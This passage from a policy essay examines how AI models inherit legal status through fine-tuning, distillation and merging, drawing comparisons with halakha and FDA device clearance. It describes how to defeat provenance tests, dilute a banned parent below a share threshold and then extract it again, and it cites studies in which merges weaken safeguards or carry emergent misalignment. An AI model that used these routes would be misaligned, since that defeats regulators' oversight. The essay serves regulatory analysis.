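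B's developer may be able to predict part of this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning and used it to predict how well aligned the models' answers would be afterwards. This gives some support for holding B's developer responsible for small changes, though it does not help B's developer know which data F's developer will use.

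### Which traits support which position

The evidence of inheritance is strongest for capabilities and for simple preferences in small models. Researchers know less about hidden backdoors, and almost none of the research here tests whether a student model inherits its teacher's safeguards.

| Trait | By weights | By outputs | Strength of evidence | Position it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Mostly pass, though narrow training can damage or hide them | Pass when the outputs display them | Strong | The first, for covered status |
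| Weaknesses | Often pass, and fine-tuning can add more | A backdoor can pass in part between models with a shared base | Moderate for attacks, thin for backdoors | The first, for banned status |
| Dispositions | Can persist, but a small fine-tune can change them | Hidden ones pass mainly between models with a shared base | Good for simple traits, limited for complex ones | The third, or the second if regulators measure behaviour instead of computing |
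| Safeguards | Often weaken | Little direct evidence | Moderate by weights | The third, for cleared status |

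## Can a model's ancestry be proved?

A rule of descent only works if someone can establish where a model came from. An official can read the developers' records or test the model itself. Public records are poor for most models, and tests are much better at detecting descent by weights than descent by outputs.

### What developers record

Publishers on the Hub can name a model's base model in a metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which more than 60 per cent of models had no parent listed.

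Xu and colleagues, led from Peking University, published the largest audit of these records in May 2026. They asked whether ethical restrictions, such as a ban on military use, stay visible as developers build on one another's models. A licence restriction is a reasonable stand-in for a legal status, because it too is often meant to pass to everything made from the model.

The team wrote a program to find each model's parents. It read the base-model field, searched the model's page for links and phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and checked names for endings that suggest a derived model, such as a quantized copy. To check the program, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 read the pages of 417 models. About 94 per cent of the parents that the program named matched GPT-5's reading, and the program found about 94 per cent of the parents that GPT-5 found. When GPT-5 found no parent, the program still named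 one in about three cases out of ten.

A second program scored each licence, adding points for prohibitions that mentioned a harm, such as surveillance or malware, and for references to an acceptable-use policy. On a test set of 200 licences, it identified 91 per cent of the restrictive ones, and 96 per cent of the licences it marked as restrictive were restrictive.

Xu and colleagues then took 1,916 restricted models with no recorded parent and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, it falls to about an eighth of its initial value after four steps.

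Some developers may have dropped a restriction on purpose, while others may never have stated a licence. The team therefore also counted the models whose licensing position could be determined, which it calls auditable. A model failed if it or any of its ancestors had no recognisable licence. A merge of restricted and unrestricted parents also failed if its records contained too little information to reconcile the parents' terms.

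Only 38 per cent of models were auditable one step from the restricted ancestor. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26 per cent at the sixth and 9 per cent at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon", the depth at which a fifth of models or fewer are auditable.

These figures measure evidence about licences, so some of the models that failed may have a clear parent. The figures also make the records look more complete than they are, because the audit could follow only descendants whose parents the program had found. A model like E, whose records are lost, would not be among the 133,812.

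The audit also examined 3,304 merges with at least one restricted parent. Publishers put a permissive licence on 6.6 per cent of the merges where only some parents were restricted, compared with 4.5 per cent of those where all were. After the team adjusted for differences such as the number of parents, the gap was between 2 and 3 percentage points. But the two groups still differed in age, so the mix of parents may not explain the gap.

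### What a platform could require

Xu and colleagues simulated policies that the Hub could apply to models with no recognisable licence. Under one policy, each such model is given the strictest position found among its ancestors. Under another, called mandatory declaration, every such model must have a stated position, and it counts as restricted if it has none to inherit from its ancestors. The team varied the share of unlicensed models to which the Hub applied the policy, and ran each simulation 500 times.

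| Share of unlicensed models dealt with | Average horizon, inheritance only | Average horizon, mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 steps | 7.3 steps |
| 50% | 7.0 steps | 8.5 steps |
| 75% | 8.5 steps | 19.8 steps |
| 100% | Over 30 steps | Over 30 steps |

A model can only inherit a position that one of its ancestors already has. Many lineages contain no such ancestor, so they stay unresolved even with 100 per cent enforcement by the Hub. Each unresolved model also leaves the models derived from it in doubt. At full enforcement, however, enough other models gain a position to keep the auditable share above a fifth.

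Mandatory declaration does better because it also resolves the orphans, but it does so by presumption, without adding any evidence of where they came from. The simulation also assigns every position itself, so it excludes false declarations by developers, which a real platform would have to deal with.

The team compared the Hub with the Python Package Index, a public store of Python software. They started from packages under the GPL family of licences, which require derived software to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of packages that depend on them from 1 (strict) to 0 (permissive). The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. The comparison is loose because it measures how strict the licences are, not whether anyone can determine them. Still, it suggests that open sharing does not by itself make restrictions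 disappear over successive steps.

Python packages list their dependencies in a standard machine-readable form. Developers have a practical reason to keep the list accurate, since a package usually won't run without its dependencies. A fine-tuned model already contains its base model's weights, so it runs just as well if its page never mentions the base model. An adapter is more like a software package, because users have to know which base model to load.

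Xu and colleagues conclude that records should accompany the model, for example as a cryptographically signed chain of licences or a register kept by the platform. They acknowledge that these methods are still at an early stage.

### Testing the weights

If the records are missing, an investigator with both sets of weights can compare them. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they share a design and training data. But a fine-tuned model keeps most of its base model's weights.

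The simplest test measures how closely the weights of two models point in the same direction. Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat this test by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, August 2026) describes a test that reordering does not affect.

Most language models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the signal passing through it. In the simplest kind of block, one table of weights, W_in, leads into a set of hidden units, and another, W_out, leads out of them. The test multiplies the two tables:

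M = W_out W_in.

Disguising a model by reordering its hidden units with a permutation P changes W_in to PW_in and W_out to W_outPᵀ. Their product is then W_outPᵀPW_in, which still equals M because PᵀP is the identity table I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Trained models of this type also share a general pattern in M, a concentration along its diagonal, which would make unrelated models look slightly alike. Thakur and Khoury remove it by computing

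R = M − (tr M/d) I,

where tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. They compare R in each block with R in the matching block of the other model, then average the results. Identical models score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

They tried the test on small language models with about 30 million weights.

| Relation to the source model | Average score |
|---|---|
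| Quantized copy | 0.999 |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30 to 70 per cent | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

The scores separated descendants from other models without error, both here and on a set of simpler networks. Distilled students scored as unrelated, which is expected because the test compares weights.

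The method also worked on public models. Two ordinary fine-tunes of Meta's Llama 2 scored above 0.99 when compared with it. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models of the same shape scored below 0.001.

These gaps are large, but the formal guarantee is much weaker than they suggest. An investigator sets the threshold at the highest score of any model known to be unrelated. With n such models, the method guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1/(n + 1), or one in eight for the seven models used with Llama 2. The real rate is probably far lower, but showing that would require many more independent models of the same shape, and few may exist.

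The test cannot compare models with different numbers of layers or different widths, and it does not show which of two related models is the parent. Thakur and Khoury also attacked the test themselves, using a small network. They lowered a descendant's score to the threshold for unrelated models while reducing its performance by only 1.5 per cent, but getting the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12 per cent. A determined supplier might accept the smaller loss to escape a ban.

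Weight tests can sometimes recover the proportions in which models were merged. An investigator who has B, F, X and M can compare their weights at hundreds of thousands of positions and find the proportions of F and X that best fit M. Bin Adil and Aamir used their tool, modelDNA, to do this for Monarch-7B, which has three parents. It estimated their proportions as 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 per cent, where the publisher had given 36, 34 and 30 per cent.

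But the investigator has to choose the right candidates. When the list for another merged model included its grandparents but not its parent, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 44 per cent. That figure reflected earlier ancestry rather than the proportions used in the merge. An official who did not already suspect X might never learn that it went into M.

### Testing the answers

Many companies keep their weights secret and offer only a paid service. An outsider can then test nothing but the model's answers.

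*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) takes its name from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars use variants passed on by copyists to trace which text descends from which. To use its method, an investigator first finds 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong. The source model must choose its wrong answer confidently and keep choosing it when the options are reordered, and unrelated models must seldom choose the same one. The investigator then asks the suspect model these questions and counts how often it gives the same wrong answers.

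In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the same answer as its base model to 39 of the 40 questions, while a Qwen model of separate origin matched on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the counts were much closer, at 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, the method caught 87.8 per cent of related pairs when Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of unrelated ones. They warn against using the score as the only basis for an accusation. A developer who knew where the questions came from could also train a model to answer them differently.

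*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two models using 250 short prompts such as "The capital of France is". For each prompt, it takes each model's 20 most likely next words or word fragments and measures how much the two lists overlap. The average overlap was 0.22 for models with no known connection and 0.39 for fine-tunes and their bases, but 0.48 for models that shared training data and no weights.

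If a fine-tune of B and an independent model trained on similar data give the same answers, no analysis of those answers can show which one descends from B. Wu and colleagues found, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, which were trained separately on overlapping web text, scored 0.40, about the same as a fine-tune and its base.

They also tested the method on five of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, ranking 33 candidates for each one's base model. The right base ranked first only once, though it was in the top two every time. In the other cases, the top candidate was usually a close relative, such as the version of the same base that its developer had tuned to follow instructions.

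Finding the teacher was harder. Wu and colleagues compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base as R1. As a group, the distilled students did not clearly resemble DeepSeek-V3 more than the other models did, since a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. The Llama-based student agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79 per cent of prompts, compared with 69 per cent for a Llama model that DeepSeek had not trained. This gap suggests distillation, but it comes from a single pair whose history was already known, so it would be weak evidence against a developer who denied using R1.

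### How a small error rate produces many false accusations

Suppose an agency wants to find every derivative of X on the Hub. It tests 100,000 unrelated models and 500 real descendants. The test wrongly flags 1 per cent of the unrelated models and catches 87.8 per cent of the descendants.

- False alarms: 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000
- Descendants caught: 500 × 0.878 = 439
- Share of flagged models that descend from X: 439/1,439, or about 31 per cent

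About seven in ten of the flagged models would be unrelated to X, even though the test correctly classifies 99 per cent of unrelated models.

Checking for several banned ancestors increases the number of false matches. The Senate's defence bill would add ten Chinese companies to the existing ban. If the agency compared each model with one model from each company, and the errors were independent, each unrelated model would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, chance of at least one false match. That is about 9,600 false alarms among the unrelated models.

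*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing many candidate ancestors together. The method measures how far the suspect model's answers are from those of each candidate, then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. It does this by repeatedly shuffling the distances among the candidates and counting how often an equally close one appears. If this is rare, the method moves the closest candidate into a set of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate is closer than chance would explain.

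The result is a set of ancestors, which suits models that descend from a chain or a merge. Qiu and colleagues tested the method with 455 models of up to 3 billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were real ancestors, the set included both in 96 per cent of trials and contained 2.1 models on average. Older methods, which judged each candidate separately, wrongly assigned parents to more and more independent models as the list of candidates grew. The new method's 95 per cent guarantee that the set includes every real ancestor holds only with enough prompts, and the set may also include unrelated models.

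An agency could instead run a second test on the 1,439 flagged models. If that test also had a 1 per cent error rate and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, only about ten false alarms would remain. Two tests of answers would probably make related errors, because shared training data could cause false alarms in both. A test of answers followed by a test of weights seems better where the weights are public, because training on the same data does not produce matching weights.

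Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool like modelDNA can make. It reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and calls anything between 0.50 and 0.90 suggestive. Even a match is described only as "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. modelDNA identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its main test and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs.

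That record is encouraging, but 107 pairs are too few to establish a very low error rate. A test that wrongly flags 2.8 per cent of unrelated pairs would still make no mistakes on 107 independent pairs about one time in twenty. At that rate, 100,000 unrelated models would produce 2,800 false alarms. The real rate may well be much lower, since no unrelated pair scored above 0.66.

Cisco, the American network equipment company, has published a definition of model ancestry with a similar bias. Cisco counts two models as unrelated when the evidence is ambiguous, because a false match can lead directly to a licensing accusation, while other checks may catch a missed one. It also counts distillation as descent. It accepts official documents from the publisher, checks of the weights, and outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited as evidence. A student model trained from fresh weights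 does not match its teacher's weights, so distillation usually has to be shown through documents or outside analysis.

This caution suits a dispute between two companies. But a missed match could do more harm to an army worried about a hidden flaw, and the army can refuse a model without accusing anyone. Section 1652 of the Senate bill takes that approach by requiring the contractor to supply the model's lineage.

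### Disputed models

South Korea's government is running a contest to develop a national AI model. Entrants have to train their models from scratch, so a model descended from a foreign one can be disqualified. Two disputes in January 2026 tested the rule.

On 1 January, the head of Sionic AI, a Korean startup, accused its rival Upstage of deriving its entry, Solar Open 100B, from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. He cited a 96.8 per cent similarity in certain LayerNorm weights, which adjust the scale of signals inside a model (The Asia Business Daily, *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*). Upstage held a public session the next day. Digital Today reported that the company showed about 70 people from industry and government its training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification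 (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*).

The similarity figure was misleading. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that LayerNorm weights in many models are mostly positive and close together, so even unrelated models can look alike. For example, two unrelated lists of numbers that both average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, have a similarity of about 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.1²), or 0.96. A score of 96.8 per cent therefore means little until it is compared with the scores of other pairs of models.

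Naver Cloud, part of a large Korean internet company, had used existing open-source encoders, the parts of a model that turn images or sound into numbers. Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reports that Naver acknowledged taking its vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. The science ministry disqualified the company on 15 January, although its model had passed the benchmarks. As The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains, the licence allowed Naver to use the encoders, but the rules required newly initialised weights. Naver accepted the decision, and Upstage went through to the second round.

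The Korean organisers had evidence that most investigators lack. Ten outside experts reviewed the entrants' technical reports and training logs, and the companies had a strong reason to cooperate.

Bin Adil and Aamir recount another dispute, from July 2025, in which an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party was able to repeat the work. This dispute was not settled, even though the score was better evidence than Upstage's 96.8 per cent because it could be compared with scores for unrelated models.

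Outsiders have sometimes traced a model's ancestry without a company's help. In September 2024, the publisher of Reflection-70B promoted it as a breakthrough fine-tune. Volunteers showed that the claims did not hold up by comparing its weights with those of other models, which they could do only because the weights were public.

### Proving the ancestry of D and E

A weight test can link a derivative model to its ancestor, just as a DNA test can replace a missing birth certificate under the Law of Return, but in both cases somebody still has to establish the ancestor's own status. Descent through training on another model's outputs is more like conversion to Judaism, which no DNA test can detect, so proof still depends largely on records.

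Those records can be hard to get for a model like D. A weight test could not connect D to B if D's developer trained it from fresh weights, and could not be run if the two models had different shapes. A test of the two models' answers might find them unusually similar, but D's developer could reply that both models learned from the same public text. If B were available only as a paid service, its developer might have a record of the accounts that collected its answers. But B's weights are public, so D's developer could have run B privately and may have the only records of the distillation.

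If D had started from a Llama model, a weight test would correctly identify Meta's model as an ancestor but miss the teacher. An official enforcing a ban on the teacher's developer could mistake that result for proof that D had no connection to that developer.

E's ancestry is easier to prove, even though its records are lost, because an investigator can compare E directly with B without the six models in between. The seven fine-tunes used about 12 per cent as much computing as B's original training, so much of B's pattern probably survives. CodeLlama, for example, remained recognisable after heavy further training. The test would not show whether E came from B or B from E, but their release dates probably would.

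A match could change who is responsible for E under the European Commission's guidelines. If E's developer can show that the model it started from descends from B, the low substitute thresholds no longer apply, and the duties return to B's developer.

The same match would not be enough for a military contract under section 1652, which requires the model's lineage. One of the six missing models could have come from a banned supplier, and an investigator could not compare it with E without its weights.

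## Models with several parents, and where the comparison with birth breaks down

Even when an investigator can name all of a model's parents, officials have to decide which one determines its status. M has two weight parents, one of them from a banned supplier. D may also have two parents, if its developer started from a small Llama model and trained it on B's answers.

### Which models can be merged

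A developer can train a student model on the outputs of any number of teacher models, whatever their design. Merging is more restrictive, because averaging the weights of two models that different companies trained from scratch usually produces nonsense, even if the models have the same architecture.

The reason is that a model's internal units can be arranged in any order without changing what the model does. Suppose a tiny network has two units, the first responding to questions and the second to French, and another network has the same units in the opposite order. Both work, but averaging them number by number gives two identical units, each responding half to questions and half to French.

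Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured this damage. Write L for a model's loss, which is higher the worse it predicts text, and P and Q for the two parents. The "loss barrier" between them is

max L(λP + (1 − λ)Q) − ½(L(P) + L(Q)),

where λ runs from 0 to 1, so the first term is the loss of the worst possible average. For separately trained Pythia models with a billion weights each, the barrier was 4.60. Since e^4.6 is about 100, the worst average typically gives the correct next word fragment about a hundredth of the probability that the parents give it.

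Li and Shen then rearranged the insides of both models, without changing either model's answers, to make their averages work as well as possible. The barrier fell to 0.23, which lowers that probability by only about a fifth. It remained much higher for OLMo models with 7 billion weights, and the method still needs two parents with compatible designs. A shared ancestor may therefore become less necessary, but ordinary merging still depends on one. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, covers only fine-tunes of a common base.

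Parent models that share a base model usually share most of its abilities, so a rule about dangerous abilities will tend to apply to them alike. But they can differ in supplier, licence and safeguards, so mixed parentage matters most for licence terms, clearances and bans based on a model's origin.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) illustrates how merging can affect abilities and safeguards differently. The researchers merged a Qwen model that its developer had tuned to follow instructions with its untuned base, in proportions from 10 to 90 per cent. The merged models all scored between 60 and 62 per cent on a test of hazardous knowledge, but their safety scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level as the base's share grew.

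### Merges with one unsafe parent

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues reported that merging specialist models into a model with good safeguards can weaken those safeguards. Newer experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what is wrong with the bad model and what the other parent is like.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged three small models with an "uncensored" version of each, then sent the merged models 400 harmful requests. The original Qwen model complied with 20 per cent of them. Compliance rose to 26 per cent when the uncensored parent had a 20 per cent share, to 46 per cent when it had a 60 per cent share, and to 61 per cent with the uncensored changes at full strength. Llama's compliance followed the same pattern, rising from 17 to 54 per cent.

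Merging Qwen or Llama with a harmless parent trained on mathematics did not make them comply with more of the requests. But the third model, from Mistral, had weak safeguards and complied with 48 per cent of the requests before merging. Merging it with either the mathematics parent or the uncensored one raised that to between 51 and 65 per cent. A merge can therefore be less safe than the original model even when neither parent would be called uncensored.

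Ma and colleagues also found that a parent's label can mislead. One public Qwen model whose publisher had supposedly removed its refusals complied with 21 per cent of requests, about the same as the original.

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. They merged adapters trained on bad medical advice with harmless adapters, after adjusting each pair so that both made changes of the same size. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to general questions after merging, as a percentage of the rate before.

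| Share of the misaligned parent | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 77% |
| 80% | 62% | 45% |
| 70% | 37% | 19% |
| 60% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |

The broad misbehaviour had almost vanished when the two parents were mixed equally. When the other parent was also misaligned, through training on risky financial advice, between 83 and 96 per cent of the misbehaviour remained at every proportion tested.

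The bad medical advice lasted longer than the broader misbehaviour. When the misaligned parent made up 60 per cent of the Qwen merge, the merge kept 37 per cent of its harmful medical answers but only 10 per cent of its broader misbehaviour. A regulator who tested the merge only with general questions might pass a model that still gave patients dangerous advice.

These results cover only adapters, and neither experiment tested a backdoor. If X were an uncensored model, its 30 per cent share would probably make M more willing to answer harmful requests. If X had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice and F had not, M would probably show little of the broader misbehaviour. If the supplier had planted a backdoor in X, nobody could predict from this evidence whether it would still work in M.

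### Four rules for M and D

Suppose D's developer started from a small Llama model that is not covered, but D's teacher, B, is covered. Lawmakers could then choose among four rules, each resembling something in halakha.

| Rule | Halakhic parallel | Is M banned? | Is D covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one designated parent, here the one with the largest share of the weights | The matrilineal principle | No | No |
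| Follow the parent with the stricter status | The child of a priest and a divorced woman | Yes | Yes |
| Let a different parent decide each kind of status | Jewish status from the mother, priesthood from the father | Yes, if bans follow every supplier | Yes, if duties follow the source of a dangerous ability |
| Ignore a parent below a set share | A trace of forbidden food in a large pot | Only if the threshold is 30 per cent or lower | No, because B supplied no weights |

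A rule that designates one parent is the easiest to apply, but it is also easy to manipulate. If the parent with the largest share determined the merged model's status, a developer could avoid a ban by merging one permitted model at 34 per cent with two banned ones at 33 per cent each. Designating the parent that supplied the weights would settle D's case but not M's, because both of M's parents supplied weights.

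Following the stricter parent suits a military buyer who fears a hidden flaw, but the ban would spread quickly. If 10 per cent of models were banned and developers merged random pairs, 19 per cent of the results would be banned. If developers kept merging random pairs of the results, 81 per cent would be banned after four rounds in total. Real developers do not choose at random, but many choose the same few popular models.

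The stricter-parent rule also fails for clearances. If a regulator had cleared both the Mistral model and its mathematics parent, the merge would count as cleared too, even though it complied with harmful requests more often than the original. The rule makes more sense for licences, because each owner's terms cover that owner's contribution. However, publishers have put permissive licences on some merges with restricted parents.

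Letting different parents decide different kinds of status fits the technical evidence best, and Israeli institutions already treat people like Vera this way. D could take licence terms from Llama, whose weights it has, and covered status from B if it learned to hack from B's answers. M could take covered status from B through either parent and banned status from X's supplier, but it would not inherit clearance from any of them. The drawback is that each statute would have to specify which parent counts, and a developer might have to trace several lines of descent for one model.

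### Small shares and mixed causes in halakha

Under halakha, if a little forbidden food falls into a pot of permitted food, Jews may often eat the mixture because the forbidden part is "nullified". The usual limit is one part in sixty. In the Talmud's example of a non-kosher egg among kosher ones, as Sefaria translates it, all the eggs are forbidden if there are sixty in total, but all are permitted if there are sixty-one. X's 30 per cent share of M is far too large to be nullified under this rule.

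Besides the condition on size, Practical Halacha, a guide to everyday observance, requires that a Jew did not put the forbidden food in on purpose. A gloss on the Shulchan Aruch, the standard code of Jewish law, makes an exception for strong flavours. According to Sefaria's text, an ingredient such as a spice that is forbidden in itself is not nullified even in a thousand parts if people can still taste it.

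Both conditions would exclude many merges. Developers choose the parents of a merge deliberately, so the first would mainly excuse someone who used M without knowing that X had gone into it. The second depends on effect as well as quantity. An uncensored parent with a 20 per cent share had a measurable effect on Qwen, and a backdoor might act like a strong spice, because a small change to the weights could greatly change behaviour.

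The rabbis used another principle for things with both a forbidden and a permitted cause. The Mishnah, translated in Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Mem Het, Part 6*, permits planting vegetables under a tree worshipped as an idol, but only in winter, when the shade does not help them. Rabbi Yose objected to winter planting too, because the falling leaves fertilise the soil.

The Talmud concludes that Rabbi Yose was only arguing from his opponents' premises. He permitted the product of two causes, and the law follows him. Dafyomi.co.il's *The Heter of Zeh v'Zeh Gorem* traces the later rulings. Maimonides, the medieval codifier, permitted planting the vegetables even in summer, because permitted soil and forbidden shade both make them grow. He also permitted eating a cow fattened on vetch that had been used in idol worship.

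Later authorities limited the principle. Some accept the fattened cow after the fact but forbid deliberately feeding it that way. Moses Isserles, who wrote the gloss about flavours, excluded an animal that had eaten only forbidden food all its life. Another early source, also summarised by Dafyomi.co.il, forbids dough raised with both forbidden and permitted leaven if either would have been enough alone, although Rabbi Shimon permits it.

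The cow is a better parallel for distillation than the rules about mothers. If D's teacher had been a banned model and D's developer had started from Llama, D would be like a permitted animal that ate some forbidden feed. If the developer had started from random weights and trained only on the teacher's answers, D would be like an animal that ate only forbidden feed. A legislature could exempt the first kind of student and ban the second, which would at least reflect how much of each student's ability came from the teacher. For M, the leaven suggests testing whether X's contribution would have produced the worrying behaviour without F.

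### Diluting the banned parent

A share rule for merges is easy to defeat by merging again. M is B + 0.7f + 0.3x, where f and x are the changes that the two fine-tunes made to B. Averaging M equally with F gives

B + 0.85f + 0.15x,

and averaging the result with F once more gives

B + 0.925f + 0.075x.

Two merges, without any new training, have cut X's share from 30 to 15 to 7.5 per cent, enough to fall below a threshold of 10 per cent. Five merges would cut it to less than one part in sixty.

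A defender of the rule could reply that this is how it ought to work, since diluting X also dilutes whatever was wrong with it. The table of misaligned adapters gives that reply some support. But a cook cannot take the milk back out of a stew, whereas a developer may be able to take X back out of a merge. Call the last model N. Because N − F = 0.075(x − f),

X = F + (N − F)/0.075.

Anyone who has F and knows the proportions can recover X if N's file stores the weights precisely enough. Rounding would make the result less accurate, perhaps much less, but a supplier who wanted to get X past a ban could publish N at high precision.

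The share is also a poor measure of influence. If X's fine-tune had changed B ten times as much as F's did, a 30 per cent share would give X about 81 per cent of the total change in M (3 parts against 0.7). When Zhou and Rodolà stopped adjusting the adapters to the same size, one harmless adapter, trained for retrieving information, removed both the narrow and the broad misbehaviour with a share of only 10 per cent.

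The merging method also affects how much misbehaviour survives. When the misaligned parent had a 90 per cent share, simple averaging preserved 85 per cent of the Qwen model's broad misbehaviour, while a popular method that discards small and conflicting changes preserved 48 per cent. In some merges, each parent's share varies from layer to layer. Bin Adil and Aamir found that it ranges from nothing to everything in NeuralPipe-7B. They estimated the overall split at 64 to 36 per cent, but few individual layers match it.

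### How models differ from children

A merged model can have three parents or thirty, whereas a child has two genetic parents, apart from the small contribution of a mitochondrial donor. A developer can also subtract a parent's contribution, and no rule about mothers and fathers covers an ancestor that matters because of what was removed. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting the changes made by safety training can make a safe model unsafe again.

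Models also have no natural mother, whereas in human birth that role existed before egg donation split it between two women. A legislature that designates the largest parent, or the one that supplied the weights, is therefore choosing whichever parent suits the purpose of the law.

The number of generations is a poor measure of how far a model has moved from its base, because fine-tuning starts from a copy of the parent's weights. In Max's family, each further marriage to a non-Jew halves the share of Jewish ancestry. But a model made by fine-tuning B lightly three times in a row may still have almost exactly B's weights, while one long retraining, which counts as a single generation, can change them far more. A cut-off after two generations, like the one in the Law of Return, would end inherited status for the first model but not for the second.

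For regulators, the most troublesome difference from birth is that developers can choose a model's ancestry to suit the rule. Rabbi Tarfon described a similar way for mamzerim to have children without that status, but it required a marriage, a birth and an owner willing to free the child. A developer can make a hundred merges in a day, discard ninety-nine and publish the one that falls just under the threshold. Lawmakers should expect developers to design models around any published share or generation limit.

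There is also a moral difference. Halakha and the Law of Return determine who belongs to a people, whom a person may marry and where a family has the right to live. A mistake can cut someone off from a community, and a mamzer bears the consequences of an act he or she had no part in. The rabbis who refused to expose families of flawed descent were sparing people who had done nothing wrong.

A model's status imposes duties or limits on the people who make or use it. A mistake about that status can hurt them too, especially a small firm that loses its main customer, but the firm can usually switch to another model, while a person can't change their ancestry. An army can therefore reasonably demand proof of lineage from a software contractor, though it would be cruel to demand such proof from a bride. For the same reason, nobody should use the comparison to treat people of mixed descent as contaminated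 goods. The rules on mixtures and animal feed are a closer match for models in this respect, since they govern what people may use.

The comparison can help a legislature find gaps in a draft law, but not decide which parent of a model should count, because the rabbis and the Knesset had reasons that do not apply to software. The rabbis tested their categories on awkward cases, such as the fish inside another fish and the cow fed on an idol's fodder. A drafter who writes "derived in material part" could test that phrase on M after its second dilution, and would still not know whether the model is banned.

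## When a derivative differs greatly from its ancestor

A derivative can end up so unlike its ancestor that the reason for its inherited status no longer applies. Its developer may then still have to follow rules written for a danger that no longer exists or, if the derivative inherited a clearance, people may keep trusting a product that nobody has checked. Developers will usually complain about outdated burdens but have little reason to report outdated clearances, so regulators have to look for those themselves.

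### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

American law lets clearance pass from one medical device to another. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the riskiest devices through premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Lower-risk devices that need a review usually go through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer only has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate.

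FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains the test. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology must also be the same, or the differences must raise no different questions of safety and leave the new device as safe and effective as the predicate. A predicate can be a device sold before 28 May 1976, when the system began, or one that was itself cleared through 510(k). Clearance can therefore pass down a long chain from a device that no regulator tested.

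*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain for DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. Such hips were high-risk devices, but a transitional rule still let them use 510(k), and the FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry went back more than five decades through 95 devices. In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 per cent of ASR XL hips needed revision surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

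In *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs, quotes the paper on what the chain had left untested. The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and head size each resembled those of earlier devices, but no earlier device had combined all three, so the ancestors supplied no evidence about the combination. The chain went back to three hips from before 1976, which their makers had discontinued long before 2008 because they needed revision so much more often than other hips.

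Manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips submitted laboratory wear tests to get clearance. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* summarises examinations of more than 2,000 failed hips, whose parts had worn more than those tests predicted. Larger heads were among the features that seemed to go with heavier wear. Since May 2016, the FDA has required premarket approval for every metal-on-metal total hip, and it lists none as approved.

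### How small changes add up

The ASR XL combined old features in one step, but a series of small changes can also lead the FDA to clear a device much riskier than the original. Suppose the FDA's comparisons were slightly inexact, so it cleared any device up to 10 per cent riskier than its predicate. After 15 steps, a device could be about 4.2 times (1.1¹⁵) as risky as the first, even though every device in the chain had passed its comparison.

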